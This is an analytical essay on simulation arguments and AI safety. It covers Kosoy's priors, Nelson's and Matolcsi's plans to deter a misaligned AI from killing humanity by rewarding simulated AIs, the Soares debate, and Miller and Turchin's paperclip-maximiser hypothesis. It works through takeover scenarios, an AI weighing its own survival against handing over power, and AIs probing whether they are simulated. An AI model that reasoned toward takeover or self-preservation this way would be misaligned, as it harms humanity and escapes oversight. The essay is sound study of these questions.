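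Kosoy conjectures that a physicalist AI and its users would reach the same beliefs if they lived in the same universe and had the same evidence. A Cartesian AI can conclude that it is in a simulation while the people next to it reasonably conclude that they are not, because each starts from a prior centred on itself. A theorem ruling out this disagreement for physicalist AIs would answer much of the worry about malign priors, but she told Filan that she had not proved one.

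Kosoy considers the strongest objection to the theory to be that the agent's goals must obey a monotonicity principle, under which the universe running more computations can never count as a loss. People often have preferences that violate this principle, for example that nobody should run a simulation full of suffering. Every solution Kosoy knows of involves accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. There is also no general method for running such an agent efficiently.

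### Trained neural networks

Training a neural network adjusts the numerical parameters of a network whose structure and running time per step are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of every length. No such network could compute the history of another universe to predict the next word, so Christiano's argument does not apply to it directly. A sufficiently capable network might still reason about other civilisations in general terms, and Kosoy thinks her three conditions could hold for neural networks too.

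Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that as a certain kind of layered machine gets deeper, the distribution of its outputs moves towards algorithmic probability, which weights outputs much as the universal prior does. At still greater depth, the distribution collapses onto just "true" and "false". The result helps to explain why such systems favour simple outputs, but a simplicity bias is only one of Kosoy's conditions. The universal prior's manipulators also depend on short programs that run for an enormous time, and a machine with a fixed number of layers cannot execute such programs.

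*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical difficulty: two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently on new inputs. Standard tests are therefore not enough to establish that a widely used system is safe. Christiano's manipulators are an extreme case of this, since no amount of data collected before the decisive moment distinguishes them from an honest predictor. A network could fail in the same way because of a goal or a shortcut it picked up in training, without any belief about other civilisations.

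The argument would apply more directly to a system in which a separate component ranks possible explanations of its inputs by simplicity and the rest of the system acts on the result without question. One participant in the debate over nostalgebraist's objection thinks that only designs built by hand from theoretical parts would work like this, and that an AI trained from a language model could notice and reject a suspicious conclusion. Nobody has tested such systems for this, but the prediction fits how current models are built better than the alternative does.

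## A promise to reward simulated AIs that spare humanity

In the arguments so far, other civilisations influence an AI at its users' expense. People could try to use the same kind of influence to protect themselves. A misaligned AI that is taking over the world might decide not to kill anyone if it thought it could be in a simulation whose makers would reward it for sparing humanity.

Rolf Nelson proposed a plan of this kind in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson suggested that people promise in advance to simulate rogue AIs like this if the AI they build turns out to be friendly. A real rogue AI would then have to wonder whether it was one of the simulated ones. He gave the plan a low but non-zero chance of working.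 In a blog post, *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he called it a possible "last line of defense" and listed ways it might fail.

In another blog entry that month, Nelson discussed a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this, and Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in his place. If so, an AI might also accept the reasoning but not act on it.

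In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included the idea among possible ways to control an AI, and called it anthropic capture. Hubinger and colleagues later used the term for a danger to predictive models. *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to the AI itself, argues that the AI is probably in a simulation, that the simulation is probably a test with an unknown number of levels, and that the simulators are testing whether the AI is benevolent to humans. The last step relies on what the paper calls "Rolf Nelson's attack".

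### Ten planets for one

Nelson meant his plan as a deterrent, and one objection was that an AI could make itself immune to threats before it looked at the outside world. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes a reward instead. He assumes that in some worlds humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human goals, and humans then settle a large part of the universe. These humans spend a small share of their resources simulating societies that are about to build general AI. A simulation only has to fool an AI that has just become able to take over its world and has not yet built anything much smarter than itself. If no computer simulation is convincing enough, the simulators can let life evolve on real planets and watch it with tiny robots.

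When a misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and it may not run tests to find out. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

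The timing of the code change matters because the plan has to work on an AI in base reality, where nobody is watching. After the change, that AI can conquer the rest of the universe. As it spreads, it will become more confident that it is not in a simulation, since few simulators would bother to create such a large world. But by then its new code will prevent it from choosing to harm the people on Earth.

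Consider an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and would turn every planet into them. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it is in base reality and earns it ten if it is in one of these simulations. If *p* is the chance that it is simulated, sparing Earth is worthwhile when

$$10p>1-p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{11}$$

The AI therefore needs to be only about 9% confident that it is simulated, if all its possible simulators offer the reward. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated, at least one in ten of them must offer it.

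Matolcsi thinks the AI would take such simulators seriously. It would ask who has a reason to simulate Earth just before general AI arrives, and the descendants of the people who lived then are an obvious answer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had already objected that simulators might just as well reward an AI for being good at making paperclips. Matolcsi replies that a successful humanity has at least as good a reason to run these simulations as a misaligned AI does. He also wrote the post partly to give a future AI evidence that some people intend to keep the promise.

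He would give the ten planets to an AI that left humans alone, reducing the reward in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover. He would give two planets to an AI that left some human population permanently alive and free, or that killed everyone but kept scans of their brains running in a virtual world. Improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't object to could earn another ten.

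An AI that only wants to survive might do much more for humans. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an AI aligned with humanity. If it merely spared people, he would give it a 50% chance, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Suppose such an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated, and that in base reality it is certain to survive if it keeps power and 90% likely to survive if it gives power up. Its overall chance of survival is 62.5% if it harms people, 75% if it spares them and 95% if it hands over power. Commenters pointed out that if such an AI accepts offers from simulators, many other civilisations could make it similar offers. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the plan probably wouldn't work.

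### Two simulations for every success

During the debate in the comments, Matolcsi gave an example to show how an AI could conclude that it is probably simulated. In the example, evolved life succeeds in aligning AI half the time, and each successful civilisation runs two simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over. Matolcsi says a young AI that knows these facts and little else should put its chance of being in a simulation at 2/3.

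There is one failed civilisation for every successful one. The successful civilisation has one real aligned AI and two simulated misaligned ones, and the failed civilisation has one real misaligned AI. Two of the three misaligned AIs are simulated, so an AI that knows it is misaligned should put the chance that it is simulated at 2/3, which is Matolcsi's figure. An AI that knows only that it is young can't exclude the aligned AI from its reference class, so it should put the chance at two in four, or 1/2.

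This calculation assumes that successful and failed civilisations both exist. If there is instead only one civilisation, with an even chance of success, the self-indication assumption (SIA) still gives a misaligned AI a 2/3 chance of being simulated, because it gives more weight to the outcome with more such AIs. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only misaligned AIs, since all of them are simulated if the civilisation succeeded and none are if it failed. If the class contains every young AI, being misaligned is evidence of failure, and the chance falls to 40%.

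| How the misaligned AI reasons | Chance that it is simulated | Reward needed for giving up one planet |
|---|---|---|
| Both civilisations exist, or SIA | 67% | More than half a planet |
| One civilisation, SSA, only misaligned AIs in the class | 50% | More than 1 planet |
| One civilisation, SSA, every young AI in the class | 40% | More than 1.5 planets |
| Both exist, but each simulated AI takes five extra bits to locate | 6% | More than 16 planets |

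Ten planets is enough in every row except the last, where the two simulated AIs together have only a sixteenth of the real one's weight. Matolcsi's fallback of using real planets may help in that case, because he finds it hard to imagine why an AI that arose on one of them would have less weight than one on Earth.

The choice of rule matters more if success is unlikely. Matolcsi says the simulators could make up for a low chance of success by running more simulations. This works under SIA, or if successful and failed civilisations both exist. But with a single civilisation and a reference class of misaligned AIs, SSA makes the chance of being simulated equal to the chance that the civilisation succeeded, no matter how many simulations it runs. If the chance of success is 5%, the simulators have to offer more than nineteen planets, so ten is not enough.

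### How often civilisations like ours succeed

Soares thinks that in a world where AI kills everyone, the people who might have rewarded the AI for sparing them hardly exist. His objection relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world splits into branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way. Each branch has a weight, which is its share of the whole. People who think they have a 20% chance of aligning AI may just not know whether alignment will succeed in nearly all the branches starting from the present or in almost none, so their estimate doesn't mean that it will succeed in 20% of them by weight. Soares thinks facts such as how hard alignment is have probably already settled the outcome.

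If success took 75 quantum coincidences, each with an even chance, the successful branches would have a weight of 2^−75, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. Soares chose 75 as an illustration rather than an estimate, because at that weight the survivors would have to give up everything they own to buy a single star for the people who failed. He guessed that the true weight of the branches in which the same people survive might be much smaller.

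Matolcsi finds such a small weight hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Another commenter supported Matolcsi with a rough calculation, which assumes that the risk of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Whether Soares was conceived depended on a small amount of quantum randomness, so a few coincidences decades ago could have changed the risk by about 1 in 10 billion, far more than 2^−75. Even an illness that prevented a week of his work might change it by about 1 in 10 trillion.

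Soares replied that he would work on the problem even in a fully deterministic universe, because he doesn't know which outcome is settled. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make the small weight more plausible. He accepted that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they had started fifty years ago, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that more than 75 would be needed if they started now, but he had not thought about it in detail. He was most confident about people who can already see the AI's factories approaching, since almost no branch that splits off at that point will save them.

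Matolcsi argues that the plan depends on how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, perhaps counting from two hundred years ago, and doesn't need the same people to survive. Those civilisations only have to be similar enough to ours that his proposal is evidence that someone in a more successful one would propose the same thing. He thinks many would, because people unsure whether they will succeed have a reason to want such an arrangement.

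Soares argues that people in branches that split off from ours recently would care about us in particular, but few of those branches survive. More of the branches that split off long ago survive, but their inhabitants have far more failed civilisations to save and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi claims that our willingness to give up resources for such rescues helps to save us. Soares says this gives us hardly any more credit than a child deserves for watching a firefighter rescue someone and thinking, "I would do that too if I were strong enough."

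Matolcsi suggests other ways to deal with a low chance of success. The simulators could simulate civilisations that are less prepared than their own, so that an AI suspects more competent versions of humanity exist. They could also put the AI in a much smaller universe, so that it would expect anyone outside to be far richer. He also considers interfering with the simulated AI's calculations so that it underestimates humanity's chances, which would give a real AI a reason to distrust its own estimate, though he isn't sure this would be ethical.

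### The cost of a year's delay

An AI that spares humanity may give up much more than one planet. Its fastest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make the planet uninhabitable, so sparing humanity could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or 1 in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The AI might also lose space to other civilisations expanding towards us. The nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, as they would otherwise have reached Earth by now, so Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than 1 in 100 million of what the AI could reach.

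Three galaxies are worth far more than ten planets, so the rewards Matolcsi first proposed would not persuade an AI that cares about such losses. It could scan people's brains, kill them, avoid the delay and still receive two planets. He therefore says the simulators should find out how much the AI expects to lose and offer significantly more.

Let *w* be the weight of the successful civilisations, *f* the share of their resources that they pay, and *c* the share of its own universe that the AI gives up by sparing humanity. If all the universes are the same size, and the AI values each planet equally wherever it is, the deal benefits it when

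$$w f>(1-w)\,c$$

The table gives the smallest share that the successful civilisations have to pay, depending on how common they are:

| Weight of successful civilisations | If sparing humanity costs one star | If it costs one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 38 billion trillion | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 38 million billion | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 4 trillion | 100 times everything they own |
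| 2^−75 | Everything they own | Far more than everything they own |

If the AI gives up only a star, the deal can work even if success is extremely rare. If it has to wait a year, the deal becomes impossible once the weight of the successes falls below about 1 in 100 million. Matolcsi expects people to be willing to offer up to about one part in ten million of their resources, ten times what the AI would lose by waiting a year. With that limit, a year's delay requires a weight above 1 in 11, the same threshold as in the exchange of planets. The 1 in 10 billion from the argument about Soares's career would therefore be enough to save a star for humanity, but not enough to compensate an AI for waiting a year.

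Matolcsi thinks the AI might lose less from the delay than this. It may need time to think before it sends out probes that it can't call back, and it could build its first factories on Mars. One commenter expects it to lose more, because a rival could appear or an accident could destroy the AI while it holds back. Another notes that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations will offer in return. Matolcsi accepts that his plan would not prevent killing that helps the AI to win. For example, the promise of ten planets would not deter it from nuclear war if that made victory more likely.

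### Finding the right AI to pay

The successful civilisation has never met the AI that destroyed its counterparts. Soares points out that misaligned AIs would want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks, so the survivors would struggle to work out which AIs to reward and with what. Matolcsi replies that simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it with that. The AI in base reality only has to be unable to tell whether it is simulated, so the simulators don't need to create an exact copy of it.

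Soares's objection seems stronger if the plan is seen as acausal trade, in which each side acts on its prediction of the other. A commenter imagined that specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits, which would allow about 10^30 possible AIs, too many for anyone to reward. Matolcsi answered that each successful branch could choose one AI at random to reward. If 1% of misaligned AIs want paperclips, then about 1% of the successful branches will make paperclips as the reward, and the amount offered stays in proportion to the amount needed.

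This works only if the successful civilisations choose AIs to reward about as often as those AIs really occur. Soares doubted that they could. He compared them to someone looking at gas that was once squeezed into a corner of its box. The observer can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the particles now, but almost no such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the survivors might give most of their rewards to AIs that seem plausible but never existed. Each bit of excess uncertainty halves the amount that reaches real AIs. If one in a billion related branches survived and had 50 bits of uncertainty left, the effective weight would be about 2^−80, too little to secure a star.

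In his reply, which included the 2/3 example, Matolcsi argued that the AI knows many facts about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the name of its maker. Some of these may be very unlikely in base reality, but the AI doesn't know which, so they are no evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner using the universal prior would favour base reality, because a program for a simulation also has to locate the simulation. Matolcsi answered that pointing to a server on a distant planet takes no more bits than pointing to Earth.

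Soares and Matolcsi made little progress in their argument until Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted. While they were working out the terms, Soares withdrew only one of his arguments. He accepted that the simulators' uncertainty about which AIs are real doesn't by itself make their simulations easy to dismiss. The simulators could also watch for real alien life nearby and wait until it was about to launch a misaligned AI, which would give them a sample from reality. Another commenter was unconvinced and thought an ideal reasoner would still notice if its world was the kind that only a simulator would produce.

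### What the copies add

Soares also denies that the number of simulations matters to an AI that cares about the world outside them. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times in each surviving branch. The simulated AIs then outnumber the real ones by about a thousand to one. An AI that wants paperclips still shouldn't give up a whole universe for a small reward in a billionth of the branches. Soares at first thought that Matolcsi was asking the AI to make this trade. When another commenter corrected him, he agreed that asking for one planet made the offer worth considering, but he still thought that the copies added nothing to the argument.

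He is right about such an AI. If each successful civilisation runs *n* simulations and gives the AI *r* planets in each, the odds of being simulated are *nw* to 1 − *w*, and sparing Earth is worthwhile when *rnw* is greater than 1 − *w*. Only the total reward, *r* times *n*, affects the result, so a million simulations that give ten planets each are worth as much to the AI as one that gives ten million. If the AI can reliably predict the reward, the civilisations may not need to run any simulations.

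Matolcsi accepts this, but doesn't want to rely on an ideal reasoner being the first AI to take over. Some AIs might be moved by the thought that they are probably simulated, rather than by a prediction of what distant people will do. Spreading the reward over many simulations takes few extra resources and might persuade these AIs too. Soares replies that counting on a particular kind of bad reasoning is no easier than aligning the AI.

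Soares also says that if an AI cares about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies, the offer is a threat, which a sensible AI would ignore. Matolcsi denies that it is a threat, because even an AI that refuses may get a server to run on and should be glad to exist. The two seem to have different AIs in mind. An AI that wants more paperclips loses nothing when simulators create a copy of it and offer the copy planets. But suppose an AI wants a high average chance of survival, and would certainly survive in base reality. If simulators add 999 copies and give each a 25% chance of survival if it refuses to cooperate, the average for an AI that refuses falls to about 25%. That AI would be better off if the simulators had never existed, so Soares is right to call the offer a threat in its case.

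A victorious misaligned AI could also make a counter-offer, by simulating young AIs and rewarding those that ignore humans. Matolcsi doubts that it would offer enough. Running simulations takes few resources, so the two sides would compete on the size of the rewards. People might give up ten planets or even a galaxy to save one Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would give up at most one. Soares expects other competition too, since AIs in other failed worlds might want something from ours and bid against the humans. Simulators might also have many unrelated goals, and Matolcsi admits that the AI might then not know whom to please.

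### Whether the winners would pay

Matolcsi's plan is a bad deal for anyone who wants as much of the universe as possible filled with happy lives, because it gives up ten planets to save one. Soares thinks that one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two half its size, so the survivors might not want to give up the planets even if the plan had no other drawbacks. Matolcsi replies that many people don't value things this way. They want their friends and children to live, and would give up a few distant planets for that. If some of them control resources in the future, they can give up planets of their own without everyone else's agreement.

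But they would be giving the reward after the danger had passed. Matolcsi worried that in a million years his future self would no longer be afraid and would decide that the planets could do more good elsewhere, so he wanted to commit himself now. One commenter compared this to a child who orders his adult self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. The commenter was not persuaded, because people who can always turn more resources into more of what they value would mind losing even a tiny fraction.

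Several participants preferred to see the plan as insurance between civilisations that don't yet know whether they will avoid an AI takeover. One described three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of a takeover. Their inhabitants agree that any planet that avoids one will reward the AIs on the others for sparing everyone there. If the AIs accept, everyone survives unless AIs take over all three planets, so each planet's chance of avoiding extermination rises from 50% to 87.5%. If the three planets always succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50%.

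Soares expects failures to be strongly correlated. He also thinks that competent civilisations would soon realise how competent they are and refuse to join, much as healthy people would refuse to share an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has a large tumour. A commenter replied that everyone would have wanted to join before they knew their own risk, and that some decision theories recommend honouring such an agreement. The commenter thought it would be enough if one in a thousand comparable civilisations survived. If sparing humanity uses one part in 100 million of each AI's resources, those survivors would have to give up about 1 in 100,000 of theirs.

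### Where the dispute stands

After withdrawing his argument about the simulators' uncertainty, Soares still thought the plan amounted to something simpler. A misaligned AI might store copies of people's minds in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them. Successful humans could likewise find AIs that had destroyed their makers and buy the makers back, without needing simulations. Soares expects such a future to be strange and not necessarily pleasant, since aliens might buy human minds for their own reasons. He conceded that the share of aliens acting to honour an agreement, and not on a whim, is "not vanishingly small".

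Matolcsi still wants some simulations as well, because an AI might eventually establish that no friendly aliens live within reach. But he weakened his promise after other commenters warned that firm commitments to distant bargains could expose people to blackmail. He agreed that nobody should promise specific actions until that problem is better understood. He now says that if humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the scheme and put a significant part of his own resources into it, unless a serious, currently unknown objection appears.

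One commenter, who partly accepted the argument, said that it doesn't change people's current priorities, because only civilisations that align their AI will have anything to offer. Matolcsi largely agreed, but thinks the argument is a strong reason not to claim that there is more than an 80% chance of AI killing literally everyone. His conclusion seems too strong, because estimates of the weight of successful civilisations range from about a half to less than 2^−75, and nobody knows whether a newly powerful AI would act on such reasoning.

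Posts have continued to cite Matolcsi's proposal, including *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* (May 2025), *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025) and *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* (February 2026). The proposal depends on the question in the title of another February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

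## Inferring the simulators' values from the simulations they would run

Matolcsi's plan depends on a misaligned AI believing that humanity's successors may well be simulating it. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer*, consider the same period of history but claim that our universe is probably a simulation run by a misaligned AI. "Paperclip maximiser" is the usual nickname for an AI whose goal is to maximise something humans would find pointless. Miller and Turchin doubt that the simulator's goal involves paperclips.

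### A survey of future rivals

In one thought experiment, a maximiser is spreading through space and expects to meet other superintelligences. It wants to know what these rivals will value, partly so that it can decide how much of its resources to put into weapons. If two superintelligences can work out each other's values, they may also be able to trade before they meet and so avoid a war.

For the maximiser, simulating the evolved species that build superintelligences is safer and uses fewer resources than simulating superintelligences directly. A simulated superintelligence might find a way to influence the real universe, and real superintelligences might regard the simulation as a hostile act. Miller and Turchin also think that there are far fewer possible evolved minds than possible superintelligences, which makes evolved minds a sensible starting point. The maximiser therefore simulates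 a vast number of histories that begin with biology and records what kind of AI each species creates.

The argument has four premises:

1. Humans will probably create a misaligned superintelligence.
2. Humans are a fairly typical technological species, so many other species do the same.
3. Misaligned superintelligences devote significant resources to finding out what rivals they will meet, whatever their own goals are.
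4. We are most likely to be in the kind of simulation that contains the most conscious observers like us.

Miller and Turchin accept that the last premise may fail if the universe is infinite, because infinitely many observers like us would then exist in every kind of situation.

They also list many observations that their hypothesis would explain. It is strange to live just before the most important event in history, but less strange if most observers live in simulations of that event. We see no aliens, which fits the hypothesis because a species that aliens already controlled would not be worth surveying. We live early in the universe's history, when the AIs that arise matter most to the maximiser because they claim the most territory. History contains enormous suffering and has no satisfying plot, which suggests that nobody is simulating it for entertainment.

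Most of these observations fit other simulators equally well. Suppose misaligned AIs run half of all simulations like ours and aligned AIs run the other half. If both are equally interested in the years before superintelligence, living in those years is no evidence of which kind is simulating us. The amount of suffering we see is better evidence. If every misaligned simulator would allow that much, but only one aligned simulator in ten would, the chance that our simulator is aligned falls from 50% to about 9%.

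How much suffering there is depends on who is conscious. One commenter suggested that an aligned AI could fake most of it, since the people who directly influence AI mostly lead good lives. A participant with chronic pain replied that the Andromeda galaxy might be fake but that at least some suffering must be real. Someone else apologetically said he couldn't take the participant's word for this, because Miller and Turchin's hypothesis allows many apparent people to be unconscious. Under that hypothesis, each reader can be sure only of their own suffering.

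A few items on the list are hardly evidence. Miller and Turchin count the world's complexity as evidence for their hypothesis, because an accurate simulation would have to be complex. They also count the simplicity of physical laws, because simple laws take less computing power, though they admit that this conflicts with the first point. Since either a simple or a complex world would have been counted as support, the mixture we observe supports the hypothesis only weakly.

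### Share, resources and spending

To compare the maximiser with Matolcsi's simulators, we need to know how many simulations each type runs. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of mature civilisations with values of type *i*, *R*ᵢ their average resources, and *f*ᵢ the fraction they spend on simulations like ours. If a given amount of resources always produces the same number of observers with our evidence, the probability that simulators of type *i* are responsible for us, given that we are simulated, is

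$$P(i)=\frac{s_iR_if_i}{\sum_j s_jR_jf_j}$$

A mature civilisation here can consist of a single AI that has replaced its makers. The table shows the chance that a simulator is aligned if both types have equal resources:

| What aligned simulators spend, compared with misaligned ones | If 10% of mature civilisations are aligned | If 50% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 92% | 99% |
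| 9 times as much | 50% | 90% |
| The same | 10% | 50% |
| A hundredth as much | 0.1% | 1% |

Matolcsi thinks that humanity's successors have at least as good a reason to simulate Earth as a misaligned AI does, so he infers that the simulators are at least as likely to be friendly as humanity is to conquer the universe. In the table, this corresponds to aligned simulators spending at least as much as misaligned ones. If 10% of mature civilisations are aligned and an AI gives a 50% chance to being in a simulation, equal spending is just enough for his offer of ten planets to break even.

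Neither side has an estimate of the resources each type would put into simulations. A maximiser that fears a war might put in a lot, but it would learn less from each additional simulation. With a million independent runs, it could estimate how often a common outcome occurs to within about 0.1 percentage points, and a hundred times as many runs would only make the estimate ten times more precise. It would need more runs to find rare kinds of AI. Humanity's successors might want to simulate their past for reasons that don't weaken with each run, such as affection for the dead, or they might consider it wrong and run no simulations.

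The computing power each simulation needs also matters. Turchin and colleagues propose an "Occam's razor for simulations", which holds that of all the worlds that could produce a given observation, those that do so with the least computation are the most numerous. Most people, for example, have seen nuclear explosions only on film, so a simulation would need to produce only the footage for them. This favours simulators who save computing power, such as Miller and Turchin's maximiser, which fakes most of human history and most of the cosmos.

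Matolcsi's simulators have principles that take more computation to follow. He wants everyone in a simulation to end up glad that they were created, even if this means giving them an afterlife. A commenter on *Our Reality* imagines simulators who give each person an afterlife of a billion years. If a year of afterlife takes as much computation as a year in the simulation, simulating someone who lives eighty years takes more than 12 million times as much computation with the afterlife as without it. With equal computing resources and equal numbers of civilisations, the simulators who provide this afterlife would account for fewer than one in 12 million simulated people.

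However, a simulator that saves computation may also simulate fewer observers. One commenter points out that engineers don't simulate cars at the level of molecules, and a maximiser could perhaps predict what AI humans will build without simulating any conscious beings. Miller and Turchin include this among the ways they could be wrong. Another commenter guesses that a simulated brain might need only about a trillion operations per second, or a few hundred times that, and that the maximiser could run just the key decision-makers in full. If it simulates 10,000 people in full while a nostalgic civilisation simulates 8 billion, one nostalgic simulation contains as many observers as 800,000 of the maximiser's. An ordinary person should then suspect a simulator who wants people rather than data. But Matolcsi would also prefer to use actors or unconscious stand-ins, so he takes his own consciousness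 as some evidence that he is not in the kind of simulation he proposes.

### When the simulation stops

Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure that they never build one. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, published in July 2025, they ask the maximiser to keep it running. A commenter had suggested pausing AI development, because the simulation would have to keep running during the pause. Humanity's survival long after creating a superintelligence would be evidence against the hypothesis, but nobody inside the simulation could observe the prediction coming true.

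The prediction also means that the two arguments apply to different observers. An AI that has taken over and is deciding whether to spare humanity has reached the point where the maximiser stops its simulations, whereas Matolcsi's simulators are waiting for that decision. Suppose maximisers run a million simulations that stop at the takeover, and humanity's successors run a thousand that continue. If each simulation holds the same number of humans, 99.9% of the simulated humans living before the takeover are in a maximiser's simulation, but all the simulated AIs deciding what to do a week after the takeover are in simulations run by humanity's successors.

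So Miller and Turchin could be right about who simulates humans without undermining Matolcsi's plan. If the maximiser only needs to know what humans are about to build, it has no reason to simulate the long period in which the AI's restraint would matter. But it might need to run each AI for a while to learn its goals, and the simulations would then cover part of that period.

### A motive that many goals share

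A commenter on *Our Reality* objected that any young superintelligence, aligned or not, would want an accurate idea of the others it might meet, so running such simulations is weak evidence about whether the simulators are aligned. A paperclip maximiser would study its rivals to make more paperclips, while an AI devoted to human welfare would study them to protect people. Both reasons are instrumental, meaning that the AI wants the information for the sake of some other goal.

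If both types spend the same fraction of equal resources on this research, *f* and *R* cancel out of the formula, and the chance that our simulator is misaligned equals the share of mature civilisations that are misaligned. Someone who starts by thinking that 90% are misaligned will therefore conclude that there is a 90% chance that the simulator is. This seems the most serious weakness in Miller and Turchin's argument. Their conclusion about the simulator's values comes entirely from their pessimism about alignment, unless misaligned AIs have a stronger motive to run simulations.

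Misaligned AIs might have a stronger motive than aligned ones to run simulations if they are more willing to let people suffer, or if they expect more enemies. It is also possible that neither kind has a motive. Miller and Turchin concede that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to each other, or that a maximiser could estimate what its rivals will be like without simulating anyone. A maximiser may also never expect to meet a rival if intelligent life is rare and the expansion of the universe keeps civilisations apart. All these possibilities would reduce the resources that both aligned and misaligned AIs put into simulations.

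Simulators with nearly opposite values could run the same simulation. One commenter proposes that we are being simulated by a civilisation trying to solve philosophy. It might worry that its own approach has a blind spot, and so watch how other civilisations tackle the same questions without helping them. The commenter finds this more plausible than a survey of rivals because humans are probably not clever enough to invent a superintelligence that the simulators have never thought of. Another participant objects that creating vast numbers of worlds with bad philosophy is a poor way to make progress. The commenter replies that the simulators may share their knowledge in most simulations, and that we are in one of the few they leave alone. Our evidence would be much the same under this hypothesis as under the maximiser one, although these simulators might care deeply about ethics and the maximiser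 doesn't care about it at all.

### Judging the outside world from inside

Miller and Turchin assume that humanity is typical of technological species. But if we are in a simulation, the simulators chose the sample of species that includes us. Miller and Turchin think a maximiser would simulate wise species less often than reckless ones, because wise species build only aligned AIs, which are less varied and so take fewer runs to survey.

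Suppose half of all real species are reckless, and the maximiser simulates reckless species nine times as often as other species. Then 90% of simulated species are reckless. A simulated philosopher who takes her own species as typical will think that nearly all species build misaligned AI, when only half of real species do. So if Miller and Turchin's conclusion is true, it weakens one of the premises they used to reach it.

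A commenter describes a method called importance sampling that could distort the sample further. Someone testing a poker program could have it play 100 million random hands. A more efficient test starts with 100,000 deals and plays each one 100 times, then plays the 10,000 with the most variable results another 1,000 times each. This takes only 20 million hands, and at least half of them go to a tenth of the deals. A simulator using this method would concentrate on histories that could easily turn out differently, so people inside would see important events depend on coincidences. One participant had joked about living in such a simulation when a bullet narrowly missed Donald Trump. If the joke were true, history would be a poor guide to how often real civilisations come close to disaster.

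These are cases of the circularity objection, which applies to simulation arguments in general. We use our own physics and technology to estimate what advanced civilisations can compute. But as *The Simulation Argument FAQ* states the objection, if we are in a simulation, our observations might be evidence only about the simulated world, not about the world in which someone is running it.

Turchin and colleagues reply that the objection already assumes that we are in a simulation, so it can't show that we are not. They accept that the objection casts doubt on any guess about the simulators' computing power, their ethics, and whether they descend from humans. The reply is enough to defend the claim that we may be in a simulation, but an argument about the simulators' values depends on those guesses about their ethics and origins.

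They also offer a version of the simulation argument that relies less on what we see on Earth. In this version, either we are in a simulation, or civilisations, AIs and other processes that create simulations are absent or extremely rare throughout the universe. This avoids some of the circularity but leaves open what the simulators want.

One might answer that a simulation must resemble the outside world to be useful. A maximiser trying to predict real rivals must model real species accurately, including their beliefs about simulations. A commenter on *Our Reality* compares our position to finding a shelf of science fiction from an alien planet. One story adds time travel and another adds vampires, but most stories keep most features of the writers' world, so any particular feature is more likely to be real than invented.

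Another commenter objected that fiction also has conventions that make for good stories but are untrue of real life. Simulations may have their own conventions, and we have no advanced simulations to study. The comparison seems reasonable for simulations built for research or to recreate the past. But we have to assume one of those purposes before we can trust the resemblance, so we can't use it to establish the purpose.

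### When simulators want opposite things

There may be so many possible simulators, with so many goals, that an AI could not work out whom to please. Commenters on *Our Reality* suggest that our world could be a prison, a training ground for useful minds, a focus group for a new product, or a mind at the end of time reflecting on its own origins. One commenter says that paperclip maximisers are a very small subset of those with a reason to care what happens in a universe like ours.

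Matolcsi thinks it quite unlikely that many other hypotheses about the simulators are about as probable as the hypothesis that they are a successful humanity. *Our Reality* gives some reason to doubt this. It and the comments on it propose several rivals that were not very hard to come up with, and nobody has a good way to rank them.

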